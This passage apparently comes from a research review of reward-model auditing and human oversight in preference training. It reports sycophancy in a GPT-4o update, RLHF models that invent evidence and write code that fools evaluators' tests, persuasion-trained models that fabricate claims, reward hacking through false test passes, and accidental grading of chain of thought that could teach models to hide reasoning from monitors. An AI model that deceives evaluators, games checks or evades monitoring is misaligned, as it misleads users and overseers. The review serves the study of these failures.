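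This result is less complete than it sounds because Kocher and colleagues compared the words with the known list of beliefs. A real auditor would see "JavaScript" or "math" and have to guess the belief. The word "Kotlin", for example, doesn't indicate that the model believes reward models penalise a particular feature of Kotlin code. Somebody has to question the model further to find that out, and an AI agent can do some of this. In other experiments, GPT-5 could query both versions of a model to work out what the fine-tuning was about, and it did better when it also had the list of words.

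Diff Mining needs next-token scores from both versions of a model, so it can't work on a reward model that outputs only a number. Applied to the policy trained on that reward, it may show what the policy learned from it. It is uncertain how well it would find a fault that nobody planted. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect. Their method still worked when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text about the hidden subject, but real preference training changes many behaviours at once.

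### What AI can run without people

AI and software can carry out nearly all the steps in these audits. Humans still contribute, mainly by setting the standard for what counts as a fault.

| Audit | What AI or software can do | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Score the pairs and count the errors | Correct labels |
| Controlled changes | Alter the pairs and run the tests | A list of changes that should not matter, and a tolerable loss of confidence |
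| Learned explanations | Propose preferences, edit responses and retrain the reward model | A decision about which preferences are faults |
| Internal features | Find features and suggest names | The same decision, applied to features |
| Auditing games | Search the trained model and report suspicions | A planted objective to score the search |

An AI can also fill in most of the last column, as GPT-5.5 did for He and colleagues. The audit then runs without people, but if the filter and the reward model are both biased toward fluent writing, the filter will classify that bias as a legitimate preference, even if the explainer reports it correctly.

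### When a correction moves the bias

After an audit finds a bias, developers try to remove it and test the reward model again. Lamparth and colleagues studied how this second test can mislead developers. Training still optimizes the policy for reward after a reward for length is removed, and the policy may start to exploit another feature that the reward model overvalues. They call this reward bias substitution.

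In a typical correction they describe, developers use the audit distribution (the responses on which they test the reward) to approximate the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as length and confidence. They then subtract the length term. In this approximation, the corrected reward no longer depends on length for those responses, so it is bound to pass a test for length bias on them. But the policy trains on the policy-induced distribution (the responses it writes itself), where length may be related to other features differently.

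Lamparth and colleagues classify the result by whether the trained policy's true reward rose or fell and whether an unwanted feature other than the target changed. They proved that an auditor cannot use any score computed from the audit distribution to distinguish a removed bias from a relocated one or from an overcorrection, which lowers the true reward without changing another unwanted feature. This holds for accuracy, correlations and any combination of such scores, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the test.

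#### A case with three features

A small example shows why. Describe each response by its length, confidence and quality, all measured from an average of zero and with a variance of 1. The true reward is quality alone, while the proxy reward is the sum of all three:

$$r = \text{length} + \text{confidence} + \text{quality}$$

The correction removes length and leaves confidence and quality. Suppose the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to this distribution times $e^{r}$. A reward with feature weights $c$ therefore moves the average response by $\Sigma c$ and leaves the spread unchanged.

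With the original proxy, average quality after training is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\text{confidence}, \text{quality}) + 1$$

The first term disappears with the corrected proxy, so the correction changes average quality by $-\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality})$ and average confidence by $-\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence})$. Both covariances are those of the starting policy.

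| Covariance of length and quality | Covariance of length and confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement that hides a new bias |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Bias relocated |
| +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The paper's appendix gives a general formula for the change in true reward, $-\sigma_{13}\,a\,w/\beta$, where $\sigma_{13}$ is the covariance of length and quality under the starting policy, $a$ is the weight of length in the proxy, and $w$ is the weight of quality. With all the weights and $\beta$ equal to 1, the formula gives the table's values of +0.5 and −0.5.

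Suppose the developers test the reward on a fixed benchmark where the three features are independent. The proxy ranks 69.6% of pairs in the order of their true quality before the correction and 75.0% afterwards. These figures are the same in all four rows because the benchmark's responses didn't come from the starting policy. Average length under the trained policy also falls by exactly 1 in every row, so checking that responses became shorter wouldn't distinguish the rows either.

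The first row could describe a model whose long answers tend to ramble, so that rewarding length had been lowering quality. The last row could describe a model whose long answers tend to be thorough, so that rewarding length had also indirectly rewarded quality until the correction removed that effect. Both models could use the same reward model, with the same benchmark score.

The theorem depends on the benchmark's responses differing from the starting policy's, as they usually do. If the auditor instead tested the starting policy's own responses and knew their true quality, she could in principle calculate the result of training by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. In the example, she would need only the covariances. For real language models, the coverage problem usually makes this calculation impractical.

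Rankings also don't show changes in the reward's scale. On the benchmark with independent features, removing length reduces the standard deviation of the reward from $\sqrt{3}$ to $\sqrt{2}$. Rescaling the corrected reward to its original standard deviation would be equivalent to lowering $\beta$ by about 18%, but it wouldn't change any ranking. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the reward's scale before and after a correction, so that readers can tell a weaker reward from one that favours different features.

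### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues also produced a relocated bias in real training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 response tokens. They ran each setting four times for 600 steps.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
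| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separated right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence was uninformative. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, did not change. Someone who checked only response length and MMLU accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

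Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues plausibly suggest that the penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they take extra words, and that reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from overconfidence. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. Perhaps the shorter answers left out reasoning the model needed, which would be closer to overcorrection. Under the paper's definitions, any unwanted change in another feature accompanied by lower true reward counts as substitution, whether or not one caused the other. The result also comes from one small policy, one reward model and a penalty whose size the researchers set by hand.

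Sycophancy, unlike some other biases, did not change significantly under the length penalty. The researchers had analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt, so a penalty on length could have encouraged flattery. Such correlations can suggest which biases a penalty might change, but confirming a change requires testing the trained policy.

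### Corrections already in use

Lamparth and colleagues re-examined two published corrections for length bias, including one from a paper by Fein and colleagues that shares three authors with theirs. They applied the corrections to five reward models and used best-of-$n$ sampling to choose responses.

The other correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length and subtracts it from the reward. On a set of general instructions, this lowered the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But that correlation pooled responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-$n$ sampling compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models all ended up favouring shorter responses, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics, all five models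 ended up favouring longer solutions, and in one case the accuracy of the chosen solutions fell by 3.6 points.

The correction by Fein and colleagues did better and still improved the results for four of the five reward models. A correction can work well without contradicting the theorem, but the score on a fixed benchmark can't confirm that it has.

A survey of 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference training found that none came with enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

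- In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, counting the two that Lamparth and colleagues retested.
- Twelve tested a trained policy or selected responses and found an improvement, but did not report what happened to a stated list of other unwanted features.
- The other thirteen did not measure the effect on true reward under the policy at all.

No method in the survey measured confidence in the policy's own responses, even though a correction for length is likely to affect it. This doesn't show that the methods caused harm, and some may have worked as intended. The same doubt applies to He and colleagues' repaired reward models, because their improved scores came from fixed benchmarks.

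An automated engineer could repeat the problem many times. Suppose an agent finds a length bias, corrects it, sees the benchmark score improve and moves on. If the correction has made the policy overconfident, the next audit may find overconfidence and correct that too, which could shift the bias again. The agent would log each repair as a success. Correcting several features at once wouldn't solve this if the agent still checked the result on a fixed benchmark.

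### A test on the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that an auditor can tell the outcomes apart by comparing responses from a policy optimised against the original reward with responses from one optimised against the corrected reward. The auditor has to measure the change in true reward and in each of the other unwanted features. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes.

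Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the corrected reward with best-of-$n$ sampling or a short reinforcement-learning run, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend repeating the test with at least two starting policies from different model lineages, because the example with three features shows that a correction can help one policy and harm another.

The test covers only the features on the list. If citations aren't on it, the bias can appear to be gone even when the policy has started to invent them. The test also compares averages, so it would miss a correction that made half the responses more confident and the other half less confident.

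#### Whether the test needs an expert

Without an expert, an AI agent can run the optimisation, collect the responses and count their words. It can also prompt the policy for a confidence rating and test for sycophancy by having a scripted user object to a correct answer.

Measuring the true reward is harder. The theorem assumes that the auditor has it, and the length-penalty experiment used known answers to trivia questions as a substitute. Software could therefore run the whole test. Known answers also made Zhou's hidden-anchor audit possible. Legal advice and essays have no answer key, and if an AI judge that prefers confident answers scores them instead, the bias can move to confidence and the test will count that as a success. The tracked features would still show the rise in stated confidence, but they can't show whether the responses became better or worse overall.

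Someone also has to decide which features are unwanted. The theorem assumes a list of them is given, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that preference data alone can't fully identify that list. They treat confidence as unwanted unless it reflects accuracy, which is reasonable for trivia. But in an emergency, a firm instruction to call an ambulance may be more useful than a hedged one, and a doctor can judge that better than a reward model trained on ordinary users' choices.

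The test therefore needs an expert when nobody can write down the correct answers in advance, or when people with relevant skill would disagree with the judge about which features matter. The expert only has to compare samples from two policies and say which policy is better on average. This is less work than labelling a training set, and an agent can do the rest of the test.

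## What human experts catch and what they miss

An expert's comparison of two policies helps only if she notices which is worse and the developers act on her judgement. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers noticed a problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, but the company released the update anyway.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models against several reward signals. Some measure whether answers are correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

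This can happen even if every signal works as well as before. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. The candid answer leads by 0.4 points if the ratings carry 20% of the weight, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 if they carry 40%.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results looked mostly good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the release tests measured it. Some of the experienced model designers who spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

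OpenAI sided with the users and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

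The testers had noticed something that the metrics did not show. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. But OpenAI does not report how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If they had vague doubts about half of all updates, their doubts about this one would have been weak evidence of a problem. Interconnects also points out that odd models are common in development and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them.

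Experts were involved in the episode, but OpenAI overruled them, so it doesn't show what happens without experts. A pipeline with no testers would have released the same model on the same evidence. The A/B test was not an independent check, because it collected the same kind of user rating that had gone into the reward. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when the A/B tests look good.

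### People misled by trained models

Evaluators who try to be accurate can also mislead developers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while the other wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check the evaluators' verdicts.

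Thirty-five native English speakers recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, did the reading task. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They saw the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether a response came from before or after RLHF.

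| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on public chatbot votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of responses that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, but the models' accuracy barely improved. After training with the reward model built for the reading task, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

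The reading model had also invented evidence before training, but after training its inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on the three to five tests they wrote themselves, and the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program for the same problem was also wrong but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540), so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

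A lack of time might explain why people were misled. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take most people about 15 minutes to read. The study therefore shows that hurried people are easy to mislead, but the benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

### A fault in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this work but found a serious problem with it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reran the training for the reading task, and their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the starting model they published already answered B 88.5% of the time.

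Chandna and colleagues then read the code and found that it cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. It therefore could not check whether an answer was correct and could reward only how plausible the argument sounded.

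Chandna and colleagues repaired the version that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. They conclude that faults in the setup may explain much of the original result. They report that Wen and colleagues replied that the information was left out deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long document either. The original paper didn't mention this.

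The rebuttal covers only one of the three training setups and includes no human evaluators. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the passages again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so missing text can't fully explain the decline they saw when they replicated the original setup. The rising reward would still count as reward hacking under the broader definition, because the answers did not improve. They did not rerun the programming experiment, but they found that its code also cut off about a third of the problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

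The human evaluators had the whole passage and still accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained. The study therefore still supports a narrower claim: training with a reward model that can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones can produce a policy that persuades people who are short on time. It no longer gives good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the reward model has the information it needs.

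### Newer models and more skilled evaluators

Newer models also learn to deceive when they are rewarded only for persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to change a receiver's beliefs. With a stubborn receiver, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. On one set of test cases, the models went from fabricating about one claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The receivers had preset profiles, so the experiment is better evidence of how such a reward changes a model's behavior than of how readily real people would believe the fabricated claims.

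Other experiments did use people, but instructed the models to mislead them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 steered participants towards wrong answers more effectively than human persuaders with a financial incentive. This shows that the models could mislead people, but not that preference training would lead them to do so.

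A reviewer with time to check facts may have an advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found false statements in 51% of conversations with AI persuaders and merely misleading ones in 37%. Across all 3,563 conversations, including those with human persuaders, only 1.4% contained misleading statements but no false ones, so someone who checked every factual claim would have found an error in almost every conversation with misleading statements. Misleading statements were harder to recognise on their own, and both human and AI judges agreed less on this category than on any other.

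None of these results shows how well experts would do in their own fields with enough time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability. In other work, researchers rejected AI-written papers on questions from their own projects, but two computer scientists comparing the same research proposals agreed only slightly more often than chance.

### How reliance on AI can weaken a reviewer

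Experts' judgement might also get worse as AI takes over more of the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared when something goes wrong.

In their account, an AI agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than its user can read them, and repeatedly asks for approval. The user starts approving without looking closely and gradually loses the skill to evaluate the work. If developers then treat approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review even less likely, and the model can then exploit the human rater to earn reward.

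This decline could look like progress. Suppose 90% of an agent's plans are sound and its user approves all of those. If the user is alert and rejects 80% of the bad plans, the approval rate is 92%. If the user is tired and rejects only 20% of them, the rate rises to 98%. A pipeline that measures approval would record a six-point improvement, even though the agent hasn't changed.

There is some evidence for the loss of attention. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an exploratory study of software developers who supervise coding agents. Even experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment exploited the same assumption. However, Passi co-wrote both the study of developers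 and the position paper that cites it.

*Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Thirteen worried that subtle bugs would pass review, and twelve worried that they were losing their own understanding of the code. These figures don't measure how many bugs the users missed.

The evidence for a loss of skill comes from tasks other than judging AI responses. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies, and early measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The endoscopy study was observational, so its findings could have other explanations, such as a change in the patients or the workload.

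The last step, from careless approval to a worse model, is still a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". The GPT-4o update is the closest example, because users' approval was part of the reward and the model became more agreeable. But those users may just have liked the flattery, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that their judgement had declined.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and the user has to keep track of a long plan in progress. That is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show how large the decline will be.

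If they are right, a developer's pipeline could nominally include an expert reviewer and still be almost fully automated. But their argument does not support removing the reviewer. They accept preference training as part of oversight, provided that developers audit the approvals against independent measures of how good the oversight is.

### Reward errors that staff found late

The people who build a reward can overlook faults in it for months. After the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures unusually often. The company traced this to training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. According to OpenAI figures reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so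 its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as others did.

A third of the goblin mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the model's outputs as examples or preference data. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed immediately when they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

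Goblins in a model's answers are harmless and easy to spot, but other errors leave no obvious trace there. Developers usually try to avoid rewarding or penalising a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If they penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide it, making the chain of thought less useful for monitoring.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally exposed this reasoning to the reward function. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, collected Anthropic's disclosures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while it was training Claude Mythos. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. A separate, smaller error had also affected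 Opus 4.6, and a miscommunication had caused a similar exposure in Opus 4.

OpenAI disclosed that it had graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.5, during some training runs. It found no clear loss in the reasoning's usefulness for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A Redwood reviewer judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

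Skilled staff ran all of these pipelines, so these errors count against relying on expert attention alone. Reading more answers would probably not have shown that the reasoning was being graded, because the fault lay in which text reached the reward function. Software can check that text on every run, more reliably than a person would, but someone first has to decide that the reasoning should stay out of the reward.

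### Which expert tasks have evidence of value

The case for using experts for routine labelling is weak. AI labels worked about as well as ordinary human ones in Lee and colleagues' tests on everyday text. Quick verdicts on persuasive answers can be close to worthless. Slow labelling is more valuable, because the benchmarks that revealed the evaluators' mistakes in the reading and programming tasks relied on answers and tests from people who had no time limit.

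The evidence is strongest for reading outputs, particularly when the reader sees many of them. OpenAI's testers sensed that GPT-4o had changed, its employees saw the goblins, and Chandna and colleagues noticed that a model kept choosing the same letter. Each of these faults was a pattern across responses, whereas Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to find the error in one persuasive answer at a time. But these examples are known because somebody noticed them, so they can't show how often expert readers miss a fault.

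AI can share this work. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unexpected failures from users' reactions. This should work well when users complain, but it would be less reliable for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which many users seemed to like.

There are fewer examples of people questioning the target, but they are informative. Chandna and colleagues asked whether the reward model had enough information to recognise a correct answer, and found that it didn't. Better labels or longer training would not have fixed that. In this case and in OpenAI's investigation of the goblins, people started with strange outputs and worked back to the reward.

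There is little direct evidence on what happens when experts can stop a training run or a release. OpenAI limited the harm from a GPT-4o update by restoring the previous version, but the update had already reached ChatGPT's users. Giving testers a veto might have prevented that harm, but it could also block good models if testers' doubts are often mistaken. Developers could estimate how often they are mistaken by recording testers' doubts before each release and comparing them with the problems that emerge later.

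## How to use a limited number of expert checks

Developers can have experts check a small share of responses, chosen to suit the purpose of the check. To correct a reward signal, experts should look where it is most likely to be wrong or where a mistake would do the most harm. To measure how often a policy fails, they need a random sample, because a sample of suspicious responses would overstate the failure rate.

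### Correcting AI labels that look wrong

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, let an AI judge label every preference pair and then ask people to correct the labels that look doubtful. The judge works from a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples. The researchers train a reward model on its labels, score the same pairs with it, and calculate a margin for each pair:

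$$\Delta = r(\text{response the judge chose}) - r(\text{response the judge rejected})$$

A large positive margin means that the label fits the pattern the reward model learned from the rest of the data. A margin close to zero means that the model scored the two responses almost equally, and a negative margin means that the label conflicts with the pattern.

Xu and colleagues rank the pairs by margin and trust the AI labels at the top. They reverse the labels at the bottom without human review, because such a strong conflict probably means the label is wrong. People label pairs starting from the edge of that bottom group. A new reward model then trains on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, and the process repeats.

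This method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels on the Reddit summaries and the helpful and harmless dialogues that many alignment papers use. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting data outperformed those trained on the fully human-labelled data. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the careful selection of pairs. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, labelling 100,000 pairs this way would cost about $10,700, compared with $67,000 for human labelling alone.

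The method is good at finding labels that are inconsistent with the judge's other labels, but a reward model trained on the labels of a judge that favours long responses will share that bias. The judge's worst mistakes may then have the largest margins, and people rarely check those pairs. The few pairs on which the judge correctly chose a short response could get the lowest margins, and the software would then reverse their labels.

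Xu and colleagues' one safeguard against this is to have people check a sample of the most trusted labels before the corrections begin. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which means fewer than 100 checks for 100,000 pairs. With 100 checks, it would be easy to catch a judge that was wrong on a fifth of the trusted pairs, but a fault affecting 1% of them would have a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample.

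### Checking responses during reinforcement learning

Corrected labels don't cover the new kinds of response that a policy develops during reinforcement learning. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a limited number of reliable checks while the policy trains on a less reliable check that it can exploit. In one of the paper's two environments, a model writes programs, and the less reliable check will run a test function that the model supplies. A false pass is a program that passes this check but fails the problem's real tests.

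The policy trains with GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt. Suppose that $k$ of the $K$ responses in a group pass the cheap check. If a pass earns 1 point and a failure 0, the group's average is $k/K$, so each pass is $(K-k)/K$ above average. The standard deviation, with the usual correction for a small sample, is $\sqrt{k(K-k)/(K(K-1))}$. Dividing one by the other gives the advantage of a pass, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

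$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(K-k)(K-1)}{Kk}}$$

With eight responses per group, the numbers are as follows.

| Passes in the group | Advantage of each pass | All passes together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 3.74 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

A false pass that is the only pass in its group gets seven times the reinforcement of a false pass in a group with seven passes. Seven false passes in one group together do as much damage as the single one, but finding them all takes seven checks. Li and colleagues therefore check whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until they run out of checks.

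Checks on these groups were also more likely to find cheating. In the first five steps of the programming runs, 55–63% of the targeted checks found a false pass, compared with 44–46% when the researchers picked groups at random. This is probably because few responses pass when the problem is hard, and honest solutions to hard problems are rare.

#### The penalty for a false pass

Finding a false pass helps only if the policy then learns to avoid it. In the programming environment, a pass earns 3.5 points and an ordinary failure earns 0.5. Suppose that 4 responses in a group of 16 pass, and all four passes are false. Scoring them as ordinary failures makes all 16 rewards equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead give a false pass $2 \times 0.5 - 3.5 = -2.5$ points, which is as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it.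 In this example, the advantage of each false pass changes from +1.68 to −1.68, so training discourages false passes as strongly as it would have encouraged them.

Even with this penalty, a false pass scores higher on average than an honest failure if experts check only a random third of passes. Before normalisation, the false pass earns an average of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3.5 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2.5 = 1.5$ points, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. Random checks would have to cover half of all passes to bring that average down to 0.5.

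#### Savings and limits

The programming runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 40 steps, starting from a checkpoint at which 24% of responses were false passes. The budget allowed checks on a third of the passes at each step. Targeted checks nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps in all three runs. When groups were picked at random, with the same penalty and budget rule, cheating rose to 36–52% of responses, compared with 53% in a run without any checks.

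The targeted runs also used 53% as many checks. The number of checks is a share of the passes, so it falls when there are fewer false passes. In the other environment, an arithmetic game, targeted checking used 28% as many checks as a run that checked every pass, and kept accuracy on new problems within about two points of that run.

Targeting did not work without the stronger penalty. When false passes received only the reward for a failure, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes left cheating at 46%, about the same as checking eight random groups. Targeting also failed with a budget of 10% of passes, though it worked at 20%. In a single run, Li and colleagues got it to work at 10% by making each correction about three times as strong.

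The experiments used small models in two environments, with short training runs that began after cheating had become common. More importantly for expert oversight, the reliable check was cheap software. Li and colleagues assume that it makes no mistakes and warn that a check with blind spots would push the policy towards them. They have not tested an expensive or imperfect check, and a human expert's check is usually both. One of their arithmetic runs used 1,498 checks in 40 steps. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need about 250 hours.

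The formula also needs pass-or-fail verdicts. A reward model gives essays a range of scores, so there is no count of passes to sort by. Developers could still send experts the responses with the largest advantages, since those affect the policy most, but the experiments don't show how well that would work.

### How many responses to sample

Targeted checks give a misleading picture of how often a policy fails. To estimate the failure rate, an expert has to read randomly chosen responses, and the number she needs follows from a short calculation. If a policy fails at rate $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples contain no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

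$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than 1% of the time, an expert must check about 300 responses and find no failures. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 responses, she must check about 30,000 and again find none. At three minutes per response, the first check would take 15 hours and the second 1,500 hours, or most of a working year.

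A developer who wants to allow one failure and still claim a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence needs about 470 responses, and must choose that number before starting. Extending the sample only after a failure turns up gives the policy a second chance to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95%.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices every failure in the sample. If she notices only a share $s$ of them, the required number becomes $3/(sp)$. A reviewer who spots half the failures needs about 600 clean responses for the 1% claim and 60,000 for the one-in-10,000 claim. Half is realistic for a hurried reviewer, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 48% of the wrong programs written by the model after its training.

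Developers can estimate $s$, the share of failures a reviewer catches, by mixing known failures into the sample. If she finds 50 of 100 planted failures, her true rate for failures of that kind is probably between 40% and 60%. But planted failures may be easier to recognise than the ones a policy has learned to disguise.

Asking a second person to read the same responses is a poor use of time if reviewers miss failures at random. Two reviewers who each miss half would together miss a quarter, so they would need 400 responses for the 1% claim, or 800 readings, compared with 600 for one reviewer working alone. A second reviewer is more useful when the first consistently misses a certain kind of failure. If a doctor never notices a certain kind of legal error, $s$ is zero for that error and the doctor can't rule it out by reading more responses, but a lawyer might find it in the first ten.

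#### What a clean sample covers

A sample with no failures is evidence only about the policy that produced it. The expert therefore has to take a new sample after each update, just as an audit of a corrected reward has to test the trained policy. If the update made no response more than twice as likely, a failure rate below 1% would stay below 2%. But as the coverage calculation showed, small increases in the probability of each word can make a long response vastly more likely.

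The choice of prompts matters in the same way. A policy that fails on 0.9% of all requests could be failing on 90% of requests about drug interactions, if those make up 1% of the total. To support the 1% claim separately for each of ten subjects, a developer needs about 300 clean responses per subject, or 3,000 in total.

For rare failures, software can narrow the search. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most useful data for safety evaluation. Suppose such a screen flags 1% of responses, including 90% of the failures. If one response in 10,000 is a failure, the rate among flagged responses is 0.9%. An expert could rule out a rate that high by checking about 330 flagged responses and finding no failures. Without the screen, ruling out the one-in-10,000 rate would take about 30,000 responses.

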